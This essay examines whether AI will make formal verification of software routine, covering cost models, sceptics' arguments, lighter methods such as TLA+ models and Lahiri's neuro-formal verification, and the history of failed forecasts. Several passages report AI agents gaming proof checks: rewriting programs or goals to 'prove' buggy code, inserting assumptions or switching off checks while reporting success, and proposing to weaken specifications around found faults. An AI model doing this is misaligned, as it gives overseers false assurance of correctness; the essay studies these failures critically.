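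How much this matters for ordinary software depends on the product. A payment system runs on an operating system that people built and documented, which is far easier to model than human biology. But a product that gets its answers from a language model contains a part that no proof is likely to cover. Tegmark proposes extracting algorithms from neural networks and verifying those. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified tools, but he doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

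An advocate could reply to the wider argument that verification "is not perfection; it's a ratchet", as *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* puts it. That seems right for ordinary programs. In the earlier worked example, with a total cost of $90,000, verification pays for itself if it removes at least 30% of the expected losses, even if the other 70% come from faulty assumptions about the world.

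### Why working programmers don't bother

Wayne's essay does not consider AI, and part of it is out of date. He argued that proofs were too hard for everyday use even with automatic solvers, citing Microsoft's IronFleet project, which took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of verified code, or about four lines a day. AI-written proofs directly address this argument, which is about *P*.

Wayne's other argument is that most software doesn't need to be fully correct. Programs that are 90%, 95% or 99% correct are often good enough, and they cost far less. He cites Cleanroom, a method that relies on thorough documentation and very careful code review, with no proofs and not even unit tests. Teams that used it properly had less than one bug per thousand lines in production, and delivered at least as quickly as other teams. (Wayne warns readers to be sceptical of such figures.)

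A small task shows why the last 1% takes so much work. Suppose a program must find which file in a folder has the most lines. A full specification has to define what ends a line, what to do with files the program can't read, and whether to follow links to other folders. The obvious program doesn't handle most of this and is nearly always right. Gergely Orosz gave this example when he interviewed Wayne for the podcast The Pragmatic Engineer, according to YouTube Summaries' *Formal methods, TLA+ and what AI can't specify* (2026).

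This argument implies a lower *L* in the cost condition, where *L* is the losses that remain after testing and review. Suppose, in the worked example, that $20,000 of extra testing halves the expected loss from $1 million to $500,000, which saves the developer $150,000. Verification would then be worth only $500,000 × 0.5 × 0.3 = $75,000, less than its cost of $90,000 even with cheap proofs and upkeep. The specification and upkeep alone cost $70,000, so verification would be worthwhile only if the proof cost less than $5,000. Cheaper proof can overcome Wayne's objection, but only if it becomes much cheaper than the example assumed.

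The optimists dispute that testing will remain this effective. De Moura thinks AI-written programs can overfit their tests, which would raise *L* again. In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) argues for combining AI with formal specification and proof because programs are useful only if they are "correct or very close to correct". Wayne could agree with that, but he and the optimists disagree about how close to correct a program must be, and whether tests will still get programs that close when nobody reads the code.

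Wayne also discusses design verification, in which engineers check a simplified model of a system before or instead of checking its code. They often use a model checker, which automatically explores every state the model can reach, so nobody has to write a proof. Engineers at Amazon Web Services used TLA+, a language for such models, to find bugs that took 35 steps to appear. Yet design verification remains rare. Wayne calls this a social problem: "people just don't see the point".

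This counts against the expectation that easier proof will be enough, because here the machine already did the checking. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a verified design doesn't guarantee that the code follows it, so teams get less for their effort. People also have to learn to build the models, even though *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) describes model checkers as among the few formal tools that don't need graduate-level education. At the database company MongoDB, a day and a half of TLA+ instruction got only one or two people started, according to *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (2026). The organizers used AI in a second workshop in May 2026 and consider formal methods easier as a result.

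Wayne has had mixed results with AI. In *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users* (Computer Things, 2025), he called language models an "immense specification force multiplier". Claude fixed syntax errors, explained long error traces and translated precisely worded properties into TLA+. But the properties it proposed were mostly trivial or uninteresting. When the model checker found a fault caused by two processes interfering with each other, Claude often suggested changing the specification to allow the interference. According to YouTube Summaries, Wayne found in March 2026 that models were still poor at proposing properties.

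In the same summary, he forecasts that AI will make formal methods more popular but not mainstream, with use rising from perhaps 0.1% to 0.3%. That is a guess, and it is unclear what the percentages measure. Kleppmann is more hopeful that programmers' habits will change. In his essay, Wayne gives precedents for both outcomes. Automated testing and code review went from niche to normal within about twenty years, while code contracts stayed niche.

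### Buyers who will not pay for correctness

Dodds makes the incentive argument in a companion essay, Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*. In years of sales calls, he usually failed to find a formal-methods project that would help the client. His explanation is that "No one cares about correctness", meaning correctness beyond the level developers already achieve. They fix bugs, but they have already accounted for the cost of the remaining ones and would rather spend the money on features or staff.

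A leader at a company that makes high-assurance systems told a Galois employee that even there, reliability and security didn't win or lose sales. The company did care about compliance testing, because it couldn't sell the product without it, and its engineers had to write millions of tests to comply.

The argument depends on *d*, the share of losses that falls on the developer. If *d* is zero, the right-hand side of the cost condition is zero too, and verification isn't worth doing at any positive cost. Dodds also concludes that when developers put no value on having fewer bugs, a tool that costs anything is too expensive. Cheaper proof would address some of his other complaints, such as that proof projects deliver little until the main theorem is finished and that their costs are hard to predict. When Galois verified part of Amazon's cryptographic library, extending a proof from fixed key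 sizes to any key size took nearly as much work as the original proof.

Some clients who asked Dodds whether verification was the best use of their money had no test suite. He found it hard to say yes, since a few tests cost little and start finding bugs immediately. A specification, like a test suite, becomes misleading if nobody updates it, so it is reasonable to infer that organizations that won't maintain tests won't take on *U*, the cost of upkeep, for specifications either, though Dodds doesn't go that far. AI agents could take over much of the updating, but they would also make tests cheaper, so a company with neither might still do best to start with tests.

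Buyers also have trouble telling what a proof is worth. For the Amazon library, Galois listed 30 or 40 technical caveats about what the proofs meant. Dodds says such caveats tend to disappear as engineers explain the result to executives, and executives to the public-relations team, until the company announces that its system has no bugs. A customer who later finds a bug may reasonably feel cheated, even if the proof is valid.

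The optimists' best answer is to change the incentives. Courts could do this by adopting Gross's view of negligence. If verification speeds up product qualification, as de Moura predicts, it would also be worth paying for even where *d* is zero. The compliance story supports de Moura if regulators accept proofs in place of the tests they now require. Neither incentive applies to software whose failures cost little. Cook (2025) observes in *Automation and Validation* that an occasional error in a recommendation engine loses a few sales, while one in an aircraft's collision-avoidance system could be catastrophic. Even if the recommendation engine's owner had to pay for every bad suggestion, that wouldn't justify much verification.

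### What the sceptics think of AI proofs

Several of these sceptics are enthusiastic about AI that writes proofs. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from September 2025, Dodds describes using Claude Code to formalize one of his old research papers in Lean. Claude got about halfway through the plan, and Dodds wrote almost no Lean himself. He thought this had probably taken longer than working by hand, because Claude occasionally misunderstood a concept and built on the mistake. Lean checked the theorems, but only an expert could check that the definitions matched the paper's. Dodds was still astonished, and he foresaw a future in which proof is "cheap, abundant, and automatic".

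This fits his scepticism about specifications. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, another article from his company, Galois, agrees that AI makes proof abundant but emphasizes a different bottleneck. Verification researchers have written dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of C alone, so proofs made in one system are hard to combine with proofs made in another. AI might help to solve this technical problem.

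The sceptics have commercial and professional interests too. Wayne now works at Antithesis, which sells software-testing tools and sponsored the podcast on which he gave his forecast. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a testing library. Dodds helps to build CN, a tool for C that combines testing with verification, so he has some reason to favour a mixture of the two. But his employer sells formal methods, so his report that most potential clients don't need them runs against its interest. Those clients had also been curious enough to call. The main caveat is that the conversations happened when proofs were still expensive, and some clients who declined then might accept a cheaper offer now.

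## The case for partial and lighter methods

A third group expects formal reasoning to spread while most shipped code stays unproved. Developers would state precise properties, let AI build mathematical models of their designs or code, and use the results mainly to find bugs. They would usually skip the most expensive step, a proof about the program that actually runs. In terms of the cost condition, they would accept a lower *r*, the share of losses removed, in return for much lower *S*, *P* and *U*.

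A lighter method can be a better deal than full proof even where full proof would be profitable. In the worked example with cheap proof and upkeep, full proof cost $90,000 and saved the developer $150,000, a net gain of $60,000. Suppose a lighter method costs $15,000 and removes 30% of the losses instead of 50%. It saves $90,000, a net gain of $75,000. Adding a full proof afterwards would save only another $60,000, so it would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

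### One rule, several kinds of check

In *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, Eisele (2026) had a coding agent build a tiny inventory system with one rule, that stock must never become negative. To reserve an item, the first version checks that stock is above zero and then subtracts one.

A property-based test generated a thousand values between 0 and 10,000, passed them to the function that calculates the new stock level, and checked that the result was never negative or higher than the previous level. A contract can do a similar job without a proof if the program checks the postcondition as it runs and stops when it is false.

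The arithmetic is right, but the system still has a bug. If two callers want the last item, both can see one item in stock before either subtracts it, which leaves −1. Even a Lean proof that the arithmetic is correct for every possible stock value would not rule this out, because it covers only one call at a time.

A design model can catch this fault. The model, written in TLA+ or Quint (a newer language with the same logical basis), would contain one item and two callers, each of which checks the stock and then subtracts from it. A model checker tries all six possible orders of these steps. In four of them, both callers check before either subtracts, so stock ends at −1. Ordinary tests of a running program would rarely hit one of those four orders because the gap between the two steps is so short. Eisele had to pause both callers after the check to reproduce the fault in every test run.

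Expanding a model from three machines to five can make the number of states unmanageable, according to *The changing role of finite-state model checking*. Symbolic model checkers can handle much bigger models because they represent states as logical formulas instead of visiting them one by one. But they are opaque, and a small change to a formula can make a check that took under a second time out.

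A model is also separate from the code, and Eisele warns that an agent can put the same misunderstanding into both. Engineers can test whether the code matches the model. In model-based testing, they use the model to generate sequences of actions for the real program to carry out. In trace validation, they record what the program did and check that the model allows it. Amazon Web Services uses a related method for Cedar, its language for access rules. Every night it compares the production Rust code with a Lean model on about 100 million random tests, according to AI Engineer (2026). Cedar suits this method because an access decision is a single answer to a single request. *The changing role* describes model-based testing and trace validation as extremely hard to set up for most existing systems.

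### Design models as a way in

Design models may be the easiest formal method for a team to adopt, because the team can keep its programming language and its code. The notation used to be a serious obstacle. Huang's *The AI Revolution in TLA+ Modeling* (2025) describes an engineer on Microsoft Azure's storage team who used AI tools to write her first production TLA+ specification in five hours, having previously only watched training videos. Huang's own first specification had taken him a month, though this isn't a controlled comparison, since two people were writing different specifications. The storage team also used AI to derive a TLA+ specification from production code, and found a potential data-loss bug by doing so.

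The consultancy Thoughtworks sees promise in design models but does not yet advise its clients to use them routinely. Its *Technology Radar* (2026) sorts tools and techniques into four rings: Adopt, Trial, Assess and Caution. Volume 35, from November 2026, places TLA+ and Quint, two languages for writing such models, in Assess, which means "worth exploring" and is two steps short of a recommendation to adopt. It explains that coding agents have made TLA+ both easier to use and more valuable. Thoughtworks likes Quint's syntax, which resembles TypeScript, because it makes specifications written by an agent easier for people to review. The Adopt ring includes agent sandboxing and threat modelling, according to Thoughtworks' *As AI agents scale, Technology Radar highlights the need for stronger controls*.

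Cheaper proof could also replace these tools. According to *The changing role*, they have offered perhaps 80% of the confidence of a proof for 20% of the effort. If AI can cheaply prove that a design has the desired property, engineers have less reason to check only a small version of it. The essay predicts a split between formal proofs and deterministic simulation testing, in which engineers control every step of the real program's execution and can replay any failure. They could use this kind of testing to run the actual Java code through all six orders.

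That prediction is plausible for model checkers, but less so for modelling. Proving something about a design still requires somebody to write the design down and choose which properties to prove, so much of what people learn from using TLA+ or Quint would remain useful.

### Formalizing code to find its bugs

AI can also build a model from existing code and try to prove things about it. This tends to expose bugs because a proof needs every assumption written out. In the inventory program, proving that stock never becomes negative requires stock to be positive when the program subtracts from it. The code guarantees only that stock was positive when the program checked it, so the proof fails at the step that contains the bug.

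Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in a post that he had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions (timing-dependent faults), according to the post, which is discussed in *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026).

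This is good evidence that formalization can find bugs in real software with little human effort. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for the verification company Runtime Verification, accept that the bugs are real. But the result doesn't show that the remaining code is correct. Claude wrote the model from its own interpretation of the code, and AI-written models often differ from the code they describe. If the model leaves out an error path, the proofs won't reveal a bug there.

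The result also doesn't show that formalization was necessary, since another round of ordinary review might have found some of the same bugs. According to Fortune (2026), Cherny has said that Anthropic's AI code review catches "pretty much every bug". If so, the 16 fixes were either for bugs that this review had missed or for code it hadn't covered.

Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) describes work at Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain. Frontier models often missed bugs in the company's C++ code during ordinary review but found them when asked to construct proofs in Rocq. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from the company's own experience. The labor needed for such work has probably fallen quickly. In July 2025, when AI agents were much less effective, Category Labs needed four person-weeks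 to prove in a design model that every accepted transaction could pay its fee.

### Neuro-formal verification

In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (August 2026), Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research proposed a procedure for developers who don't know formal methods. The developer states an assertion in an ordinary programming language such as Python. An AI agent builds formal models of the program and its environment, and a verification tool checks a proof about those models.

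One example is a function that adds 1 to every number in a list and returns the average. The assertion is that the result equals the original average plus 1. Lahiri assumes exact fractions, because rounding could make the assertion false. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent reads the documentation and writes a formal definition of Python's `sum`, along with the precondition that the list is not empty. It does this before seeing the assertion, so that it can't tailor the definitions to the proof.
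2. The agent translates the program into Dafny. It must tag each line with the Python line it represents or mark it as an addition. An automatic check rejects untagged lines.
3. The agent translates the assertion into Dafny.
4. The agent searches for a proof and Dafny checks it. The main fact it needs is that adding 1 to each of *n* numbers adds *n* to their sum. The agent may add intermediate steps to the proof, but may not alter the translated program, the definitions, the precondition or the assertion.
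5. The agent explains the proof in terms of the original Python program.

A failed proof search doesn't mean the program has a bug, because the agent may have missed the proof. To report a bug, the agent has to propose an input and prove that the program violates the assertion on that input. For example, a programmer might add 1 to the total instead of to each number. On the list [0, 0], the function then returns 1/2, but the assertion requires 1.

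Dafny's guarantee covers only the models. Nobody has proved that the Dafny program behaves like the Python program, or that the agent understood the documentation. Lahiri therefore calls the method "formal program reasoning" and judges it by how often its verdicts are right. He suggests that it could be invaluable at about 99.99% accuracy.

His experiment fell well short of that. It used GPT-5.6 Sol on 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones, with a median length of seven lines. It started with ready-made assertions and left out the final explanation.

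| Method | Verdicts on 206 programs | Correct verdicts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-formal verification with Dafny | 128 | 118 | 92% |
| Neuro-formal verification with CBMC, bugs only | 72 | 65 | 90% |
| The model's opinion, without a proof | 206 | 148 | 72% |
| Agent and Dafny without the safeguards | About 202 | About 101 | 50% |

CBMC searches C programs for errors within a limited number of loop repetitions, so here the agent translated the Python into C.

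The last row shows a general risk of AI-written proofs. Without the safeguards, the agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. It usually rewrote the program or changed the goal, and sometimes assumed what it needed. Its proofs therefore gave no information about whether the original program was correct.

Most of the errors that remained with the safeguards came from misjudging which inputs were allowed. For example, one function computes 2ⁿ modulo *p*, and the agent showed that the assertion fails for a negative *p*. Lahiri counted this as an error because the documentation could reasonably mean that *p* must be positive. In a more worrying case, a function that should have returned the largest number in a list returned one more than that. The agent copied the faulty code into its definition of `max`, so Dafny proved that the function matched the definition.

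The programs are much simpler than most production software and come from a public collection of exercises that the model had probably seen in training. The results also depended on the model. With GPT-5 mini, the procedure proved 38 of the 103 buggy programs correct, compared with 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### False alarms and false confidence

Advocates of full proof argue that an unsound check invites false confidence. Tolmach and Klaus have the same concern about "vibe-formalization", meaning proofs about models that nobody checked, against specifications that nobody reviewed. A team that sees the word "proof" may cut back on testing and end up with worse software. For guarantees about actual code, Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator based on a formal definition of the programming language, ideally one that has been proved correct. Fixing a bug in such a translator corrects every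 translation the bug affects, while correcting an AI-written translation fixes only that translation.

Supporters of lighter methods can reply that developers value a tool for the bugs it finds per hour of work, and that it need not be sound to find them. Microsoft's experience supports this. Lean reports that bug-finding systems built on Z3 caught thousands of defects there, even though proofs of whole programs were too brittle. Lahiri likewise describes earlier tools, such as one for checking device drivers, that were valuable because they found obscure defects that an engineer could confirm and fix.

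Lahiri's error rates help show where this reply works. Half of his programs were buggy, which is unlikely to be typical. If 100 of 1,000 programs were buggy and the same rates held, the bug-finding part of the procedure would report about 46 real bugs and 52 false alarms. The proving part would produce about 634 proofs, 5 of them for buggy programs.

Most of the bug reports would be wrong, but developers could often check them quickly by running the program on the suggested input, so reading 98 reports to find 46 bugs may well be worth the time. More than 99% of the proofs would be right, but the 5 false ones would come with no input to test, so the bugs they missed could go unnoticed until the software failed. The reply therefore justifies using an unsound tool to find bugs, but not to approve code that nobody will read, which is the use Kleppmann's forecast depends on.

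### Whether this would be verification by default

None of these methods counts as verification by default, because none produces a machine-checked proof about the shipped code. Property-based tests check only some inputs, and a model checker checks a design without proving that the code follows it. Neuro-formal verification comes closest because each of its Dafny verdicts includes a checked proof, but that proof is about a translation that may be wrong. The method would qualify if a verified translator replaced the agent in steps 2 and 3 and the model of the environment were sound. Lahiri's framework allows for symbolic translation, though his experiment relied entirely on AI.

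Lighter methods could still lead to full verification. A team that has already written and reviewed its properties has covered part of *S*, so a later proof would take less additional work. But the team would also have fixed many of its bugs by then, so the proof would prevent fewer losses.

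## Earlier predictions of routine verification and why they failed

Computer scientists have been predicting routine verification for more than fifty years, and so far they have been wrong. How much this counts against Kleppmann's forecast depends on why they were wrong. If the only obstacle was the labour of writing proofs, AI may be about to remove it, and the earlier failures are only weak evidence against his forecast. But if other obstacles would have kept verification from becoming routine anyway, they could still do so.

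### The first forecasts

In *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), Robert Floyd showed how to attach logical assertions to points in a program and prove that each one holds whenever execution reaches it. Hoare, in *The Verifying Compiler* (2003), credits Floyd with combining Turing's earlier use of assertions to check a program with McCarthy's earlier suggestion that a computer could do the checking.

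Tony Hoare turned Floyd's method into a system of proof rules in 1969. He didn't expect proofs of substantial programs to become common until proof techniques improved a great deal, but he thought the rising cost of programming errors would eventually make proofs worthwhile. In terms of the cost condition, he expected *P* to fall and *L* to rise, though he gave no date.

In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, Edsger Dijkstra predicted that before the end of the decade, programmers would build the kind of system that then strained their abilities with a few per cent of the labour, and that these systems would be virtually free of bugs. He expected programmers to develop each program together with a proof that people would write and read. Nothing of the kind had happened by 1980.

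Handwritten proofs were also less reliable than they looked. In 1971 Hoare published a proof of FIND, a short program that finds the element of a given rank in a list, and wished for a computer to help with the lemmas and perhaps check the proofs. According to *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019), Jean-Christophe Filliâtre published a machine-checked version in 2007 and noticed that Hoare's argument for why the program always finishes did not meet the formal requirements.

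Some researchers planned their careers around early success in software verification. According to the memoir *Michael John Caldwell Gordon* (2018), Mike Gordon, who developed the proof assistant HOL, chose to verify hardware in the 1970s because software verification seemed likely to be solved soon. By 1988 he was thinking about using HOL on software.

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense tried to create demand for proofs. Its security evaluation criteria, first issued in 1983 and known as the Orange Book, reserved the highest class, A1, for systems with a "verified design". The developer had to write a formal security policy and a formal top-level specification, and prove that the specification obeyed the policy. An informal argument was enough to connect the specification to the code. The criteria left proof of the source code to a future class beyond A1. The Orange Book made no forecast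 about verification, but few vendors ever met the A1 requirements.

### Proofs that nobody would read

The best-known attack on these hopes, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), declared that verification was "bound to fail". Its argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Somebody explains a proof to colleagues, referees read it, and other mathematicians restate it, generalize it and use it in their own work. Each step can expose a mistake. For example, Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

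A program proof would get none of this attention. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that even a small program could need dozens of pages of shallow algebra, and reprinted a dense condition from one such proof to show how unpleasant it was to read. If nobody reads a proof or reuses it, people have to accept it on faith or not at all.

They also considered automatic verification. In their scenario, a programmer feeds 300 lines of code into a verifier and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought such a machine was out of the question, but expected that if it did exist, programmers would trust it too much and remove other safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, had already left out special provisions for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

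Their remaining objections were more practical. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications of real systems could be about as large as the systems themselves and might change daily. By one estimate, user interfaces and error messages made up more than half the code in a production system. Nobody had reason to expect a proof to survive a one-line change to the program.

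The journal printed a batch of letters in reply, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. In one of them, Leslie Lamport, who later created TLA+, objected that mathematicians do not decide whether a theorem is correct by holding an election. De Millo and colleagues had called it basically impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for real work, and a stronger reply to that claim came decades later with Xavier Leroy's verified C compiler. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, reports that the compiler succeeded with little precedent and made people more confident in both the compiler and the software compiled with it. De Millo and colleagues' prediction failed as clearly as Dijkstra's did. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, relates that when an editor chose their paper for a collection of classics, a colleague of the editor accused it of polemical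 overreach.

Proof checkers have largely answered the argument about reading proofs, though people still have to read the theorem. The practical objections have held up much better. Dodds repeats several of them in his essay on specifications. He already concedes that verification works in a niche, and a compiler belongs to that niche.

The worry about misplaced trust is harder to judge. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) rejects it because it assumes the worst about engineers. That dismissal seems too quick, since in Dodds's experience companies readily drop the caveats from a proof.

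The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in 1988. He accepted that people can prove things about a program running on an abstract machine, which follows its rules by definition. But he argued that a real computer is a physical object, and whether it follows those rules is an empirical question, so no proof can guarantee what it will do. De Millo and colleagues doubted that anybody would have good reason to believe a program proof, but Fetzer's objection would apply even to a proof that everybody had read and believed.

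Ten researchers complained in an angry letter to the journal that Fetzer had misunderstood what verification was for. A structural engineer's calculations also describe an idealized bridge, and engineers still find them useful. Fetzer's point limits *r*, as Hatfield-Dodds's does, but it does little to explain why verification stayed rare, because most everyday bugs would be bugs on a perfect machine too, and a proof could have removed many of them.

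### Reliable software without proof

Hoare, who had himself hoped for proofs of correctness, gave a better explanation in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He recalled that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to predict that errors would severely limit the size of programs, because professional programmers left roughly one to ten errors in every thousand lines and any of them might bring down the whole system. Yet by 1996 telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code. Donald MacKenzie had also found that software errors explained only about ten of the several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers.

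Proof had played almost no direct part in making software reliable. Hoare credited ordinary engineering discipline. Managers made designers defend their work in reviews before a project could continue. Good teams treated a failed test as a sign of faulty methods, and fixed those as well as the bug. Programmers also built in a lot of redundancy. In some telephone systems, checking programs searched the central tables for implausible entries and reset them, which raised the average time between crashes from hours to months.

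One of Hoare's explanations concerns debugging. Customers use even general-purpose programs in much the same ways, so the errors that matter most tend to show up early. Programmers can fix those and tolerate the errors that hardly ever appear. Hoare compared the two kinds of error to mosquitoes that bite at once and mosquitoes that hardly ever bite.

Hoare estimated how many rare errors a mature system might contain. If 100 new errors appear each year, and each is so rare that it would not be expected to occur again for 5,000 years, the system contains about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors. Fixing every one that appears would remove only a fifth of them in 1,000 years. Hoare concluded that past a certain stage, both the supplier and the customer are better off leaving these errors alone.

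This supports Wayne's argument that testing makes *L* small and explains why. But it assumes that errors come up by chance, and an attacker who finds a rare error can trigger it every day. It also describes mature code that thousands of customers have already tested by using it, but newly generated code has no such history.

Hoare did think research on proof had helped indirectly. Attempts to make programs easier to reason about had influenced type checking, structured programming (avoiding arbitrary jumps) and the practice of hiding a module's internal data. About twenty years later, Cook returned to Hoare's question and found that systems had become far larger while formal methods were still uncommon.

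### The verifying compiler

In 2003 Hoare tried again, proposing that researchers spend ten years or more, and as much as a thousand person-years, on a compiler that would check a program's stated properties by logical reasoning before the program ran. He said researchers had abandoned this challenge in the 1970s because machines were too slow for proof and because hardware manufacturers wrote most of the software, usually in assembler, and kept it secret. By 2003 solvers were much faster, and open-source code was stable and widely used enough to justify the effort.

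Hoare defined success as a verifying compiler that was a standard tool in a widely used programming toolset and that researchers had used to check the structural integrity and security of millions of lines of open-source code. He looked forward to a time when normal commercial software would have an 80% chance of needing no correction in its first ten years.

Later papers set deadlines. Hoare wrote in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* (2005) that "We only have fifteen years left" to meet the challenge within fifty years of its first proposal, or by about 2020. In *Verified software* (2005), Hoare and Misra expected a collection of over a million lines of verified code within twenty years. *The Verified Software Initiative* (Hoare, Misra and colleagues, 2007) allowed fifteen years to produce realistic verified programs that could replace unverified ones in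 service.

In September 2022, fifteen years after that manifesto, its co-author Natarajan Shankar was still describing the work as laying a foundation. *The Verified Software Programme* (Shankar, 2022) describes a six-week research programme with speakers from Microsoft and Amazon, but gives no count of verified lines. Tools such as Dafny and GNATprove now do much of what Hoare asked of a verifying compiler, but ordinary programmers don't use them.

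The organizers foresaw some of the trouble. The manifesto says the project "may well fail" and describes the lack of a long-term commitment from any funding agency as a problem, so a shortage of money may be part of the explanation. It also says that companies in a hurry to enter a market treat correctness as secondary. But Hoare and Misra had chosen to postpone the commercial, legal and social questions until the science was done. Those questions include *d*, the share of losses that falls on the developer.

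One of their forecasts is still open, and AI could make it come true. They predicted that in 20 to 50 years, between 2025 and 2055, tools would catch most remaining mistakes in ordinary programming as automatically as compilers catch type errors.

### Where verification did become routine

By 2007, according to Hoare and colleagues, industry was using verification extensively in hardware design and on some kinds of software, such as device drivers.

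Chipmakers adopted formal verification largely because of one expensive mistake. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions because a few entries were missing from a lookup table. Intel could not repair the chips it had sold, so it offered replacements and took a charge of $475 million. Intel and AMD then began proving that their arithmetic circuits were correct. By 2009 Intel engineers reported that formal verification had replaced much of the testing of one processor's execution engine, which carries out arithmetic and logical instructions.

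A device driver is the program an operating system uses to control a piece of hardware, such as a printer. Other companies wrote many of the drivers for Windows, but when a faulty one crashed the whole computer, customers tended to blame Microsoft. Microsoft developed a tool that automatically checks a driver's code against rules for dealing with Windows. For example, a driver that has taken a lock (a claim to exclusive use of some data) must release it before taking it again.

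In both cases the specification was short, stable and reusable. Division means the same thing on every chip, and Microsoft could apply one set of rules to thousands of drivers. If the $40,000 specification in the earlier worked example served 100 programs, it would cost $400 per program. The checking was also highly automated, at least for drivers. The company that paid for the tools also suffered from the bugs, so *d* was high.

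Neither case is verification by default. The driver rules cover a few selected properties, much like Gold, and the arithmetic unit is only one part of a processor. Few ordinary applications have specifications as easy to share.

### Which of the old causes AI removes

People who work on verification tend to blame its slow adoption in industry on a lack of skills. In a 2020 survey of 130 formal methods experts by Hubert Garavel and colleagues, the most common explanation was that engineers lacked training. The 2007 manifesto also mentions a shortage of qualified researchers, and programmers' inexperience at specifying what their programs should do. Experts in a method may be inclined to think others need more training in it, and the history suggests several other causes.

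| Cause of past failures | What AI does to it |
|---|---|
| Proofs took too much skilled labour | Removes much of it, if recent progress continues |
| Few engineers had the training | Removes the need to write proofs by hand; leaves the need to understand specifications |
| Real requirements were hard to specify | Mostly leaves it |
| Code changed and proofs broke | Could go either way: AI can repair proofs, but it also changes code faster |
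| Testing and review were good enough | Worsens it where AI makes tests cheaper; weakens it where people stop reading code |
| Developers bore few of the losses | Leaves it |

AI makes the most difference to the first cause, which was present in every failure described above. Dijkstra expected people to write the proofs, and even Hoare's verifying compiler would have needed programmers to supply many of the assertions. The past failures are therefore weaker evidence against verification becoming routine than a list of missed deadlines suggests.

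But we can't tell from the record whether easier proofs would have made verification routine, because proofs about ordinary code have always taken a lot of work. The closest test is the history of tools that needed no handwritten proof. Microsoft's driver checker caught on where the company had a reusable set of rules and a reason to care. According to Wayne, model checkers for designs mostly have not caught on. The earlier failures are therefore weak evidence against the forecast that new software will routinely reach Silver, where the language supplies most of the specification. They are stronger evidence against the forecast that developers will write down what an ordinary product is supposed to do and ship it with a proof.

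## How far AI has lowered the cost of proof

The optimists' case depends on AI having removed most of the skilled labour from proof. Rough comparisons from two projects suggest that AI has cut this labour by a factor of about 6 to 40. In both projects, experts worked on software that suits verification, so the saving for an ordinary application could be much smaller.

### The seL4 baseline

The seL4 kernel is the usual benchmark for proof effort. Its team finished the proof in 2009, after about 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and, at 2,000 working hours a year, 4.6 hours of work for each line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, notes that the original proof covered only 7,500 of those lines, which raises the figure to about 5.3 hours per verified line.

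The proof took far more work than any other part of the project. The team spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel, including a prototype, and four person-months on its top-level specification.

About nine of the 20 person-years went into research on tools and libraries, much of which later proofs could reuse. The team expected to need six person-years to prove a similar kernel correct, or about 1.4 hours per line. The factor by which a new method appears to reduce effort is therefore more than three times as large when it is compared with the original project instead of that estimate.

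### From no saving to a claimed fortyfold saving

AI probably saved Dodds no time when he formalized his old paper in Lean in September 2025. According to Galois, the agent typically got a step roughly right and then needed at least one more round with him, and each request took five to ten minutes. The judgment about time saved is one expert's impression, and Dodds didn't do the same job by hand for comparison.

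Ten months later, Philipp estimated that AI agents had cut the human labour needed to produce verified SPARK code by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate comes from one program, FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Philipp supervised an agent for about six hours while it wrote the program and proved it free of run-time errors. A junior SPARK developer needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and prove a comparable version, which is 40 times as long. Counting the time spent on review and on preparing the agent's reusable instructions lowers the ratio to about 20. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative only.

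The ratio doesn't measure the time saved on proof alone, because the developer's six weeks included writing the program. An agent would have saved much of that time even if nobody had wanted a proof. The comparison also applies only to the Silver level, and Philipp gives no such figure for the algorithms that reached Platinum. All the Silver proofs went through despite a serious fault in FrodoKEM itself, where one routine encoded messages correctly for the smallest version of the scheme but wrongly for the larger ones. Standard test vectors later exposed the fault.

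Computing was a minor expense. FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme and the SSH program together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Supervision would be harder to eliminate. On an early module, the agent could not complete some proofs, so it inserted statements that made the prover assume the missing facts and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent switched off checking for many parts of the code. A person has to watch for that, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, is legitimately left out of the proof.

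### What the Lean experiments proved

The zlib experiment that de Moura cites had a more ambitious goal than Silver. The AI system first wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format and ran the library's existing tests on it. It then stated and proved the main properties. The central theorem is that, at every compression level, compressing any data shorter than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) and then decompressing it succeeds and returns exactly the original. The size limit comes from the way the AI constructed the proof, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

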